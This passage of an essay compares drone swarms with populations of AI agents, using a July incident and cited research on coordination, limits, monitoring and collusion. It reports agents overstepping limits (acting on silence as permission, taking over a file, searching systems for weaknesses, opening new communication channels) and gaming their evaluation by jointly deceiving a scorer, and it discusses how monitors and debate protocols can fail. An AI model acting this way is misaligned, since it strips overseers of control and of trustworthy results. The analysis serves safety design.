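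Agents may also replace a broken link. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced an internal system, which erased an earlier message board. By the end of 8 July, agents in the new runs had set up two more boards, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. Software agents may find another channel that nobody thought to close, which a jammed drone cannot do.

The rule that drones must not treat silence as permission applies directly to AI agents. In one episode, an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. In another, an agent waited for the silent owner of a shared file, announced a countdown and then took over. The owner accepted this when it returned. The second agent was more careful, but it could not tell whether the owner had stopped or was busy, just as a drone cannot tell whether a silent neighbour has been destroyed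 or jammed.

### Limits that agents may try to get round

As with drones, it is easier to specify limits on outcomes for AI agents than to specify acceptable group behaviour. Just as a drone can be kept within a boundary, agents can be limited in which computers they can reach, which accounts they can use and how much they can spend. A developer can enforce these limits outside the model, as runtime assurance does on a drone, so that they do not depend on how the model reasons.

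Limits on a whole group are easier to enforce on software agents than on drones. If 1,200 agents may each spend $100, together they can spend $120,000 without any of them breaking a rule. But if every payment goes through one account, the bank or the developer can cap the total at $5,000. A swarm of twelve drones cannot keep a shared count like this once jamming has split it into two groups.

However, software agents have no natural equivalent of the physical limits that a battery or warhead places on a drone. A drone with a range of three kilometres cannot extend it by reasoning. An agent's limits are software, and the July agents spent days looking for weaknesses in the systems around them. The box-riding seekers in the hide-and-seek game also exploited a flaw, but only after millions of games, whereas the July agents planned, shared what they found and tried again within hours. Limits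 on such agents have to withstand a deliberate search for flaws by the whole population.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists stronger network and access protections among the company's responses, along with monitoring of the models' written reasoning and changes to training. It also claims that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, though this is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical case. Combining access limits with monitoring is still sensible, because access limits can hold even if nobody understands what the agents are doing, and monitoring may catch agents working towards a breach before they find one.

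Overseers can read AI agents' reasoning, but they can't do the same with drones, whose control software does not produce written explanations. In July, reading the agents' reasoning revealed that many recognised they were exceeding their task. But *Xeno-Interpretability* points out that a monitor may identify what a group is doing and still have a poor explanation of why. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may also share their mistakes, like a hundred drones that all mistake the same bus for a truck.

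### Does the comparison mislead?

The argument against learning from robot swarms is that the hardest problems with AI agents have no parallel in swarms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven contributing factors, including network effects, selection pressures and emergent agency.

Research on drone swarms contains plenty of evidence on miscoordination, from traffic jams to duplicated attacks, and some thought experiments on conflict between swarms. It contains almost no evidence on collusion, in which agents cooperate in ways that people do not want. No drone in the public flight record worked with others to deceive its designers. The July agents worked together to try to deceive their scorer, which someone who knew only about flocking and consensus would not have predicted.

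Collusion also raises the question of whether a group has a goal of its own, which seldom matters for drones. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) formalizes the question of when several LLM agents act as if they were one agent. It gives the example of a safety method in which two models debate and a judge relies on each to expose the other's errors. The method fails if the debaters pursue a shared goal, even though the debate may look normal.

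A comparison can be useful without covering everything. The mathematics of the naming game assumes members far simpler than a language model, yet it reproduced the way Ashery and colleagues' groups reached agreement. The mean-field model also came close to the critical share in very large groups. When agents choose between a few options and respond mainly to what others have chosen, their inner complexity may have little effect on the group's overall pattern, though it did affect which letter won. Such models become much less useful once agents can propose their own options.

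Swarm research helps predict how a choice, an error or an instruction will spread among AI agents once some have it, but it offers little help in predicting what they will think of doing.

This gives developers a reason to keep interactions between agents simple where they can. *Agentic Microphysics* says LLM populations are distinctive because people can design how the agents interact. That distinguishes them from crowds and ant colonies, but people can design how drones interact too. A developer could let agents send one another only a few fixed messages, such as "finished", "failed" or "need a person", and route everything else through a supervisor. The agents would lose much of the benefit of sharing ideas, and the restriction would work only while they had no other way to communicate.
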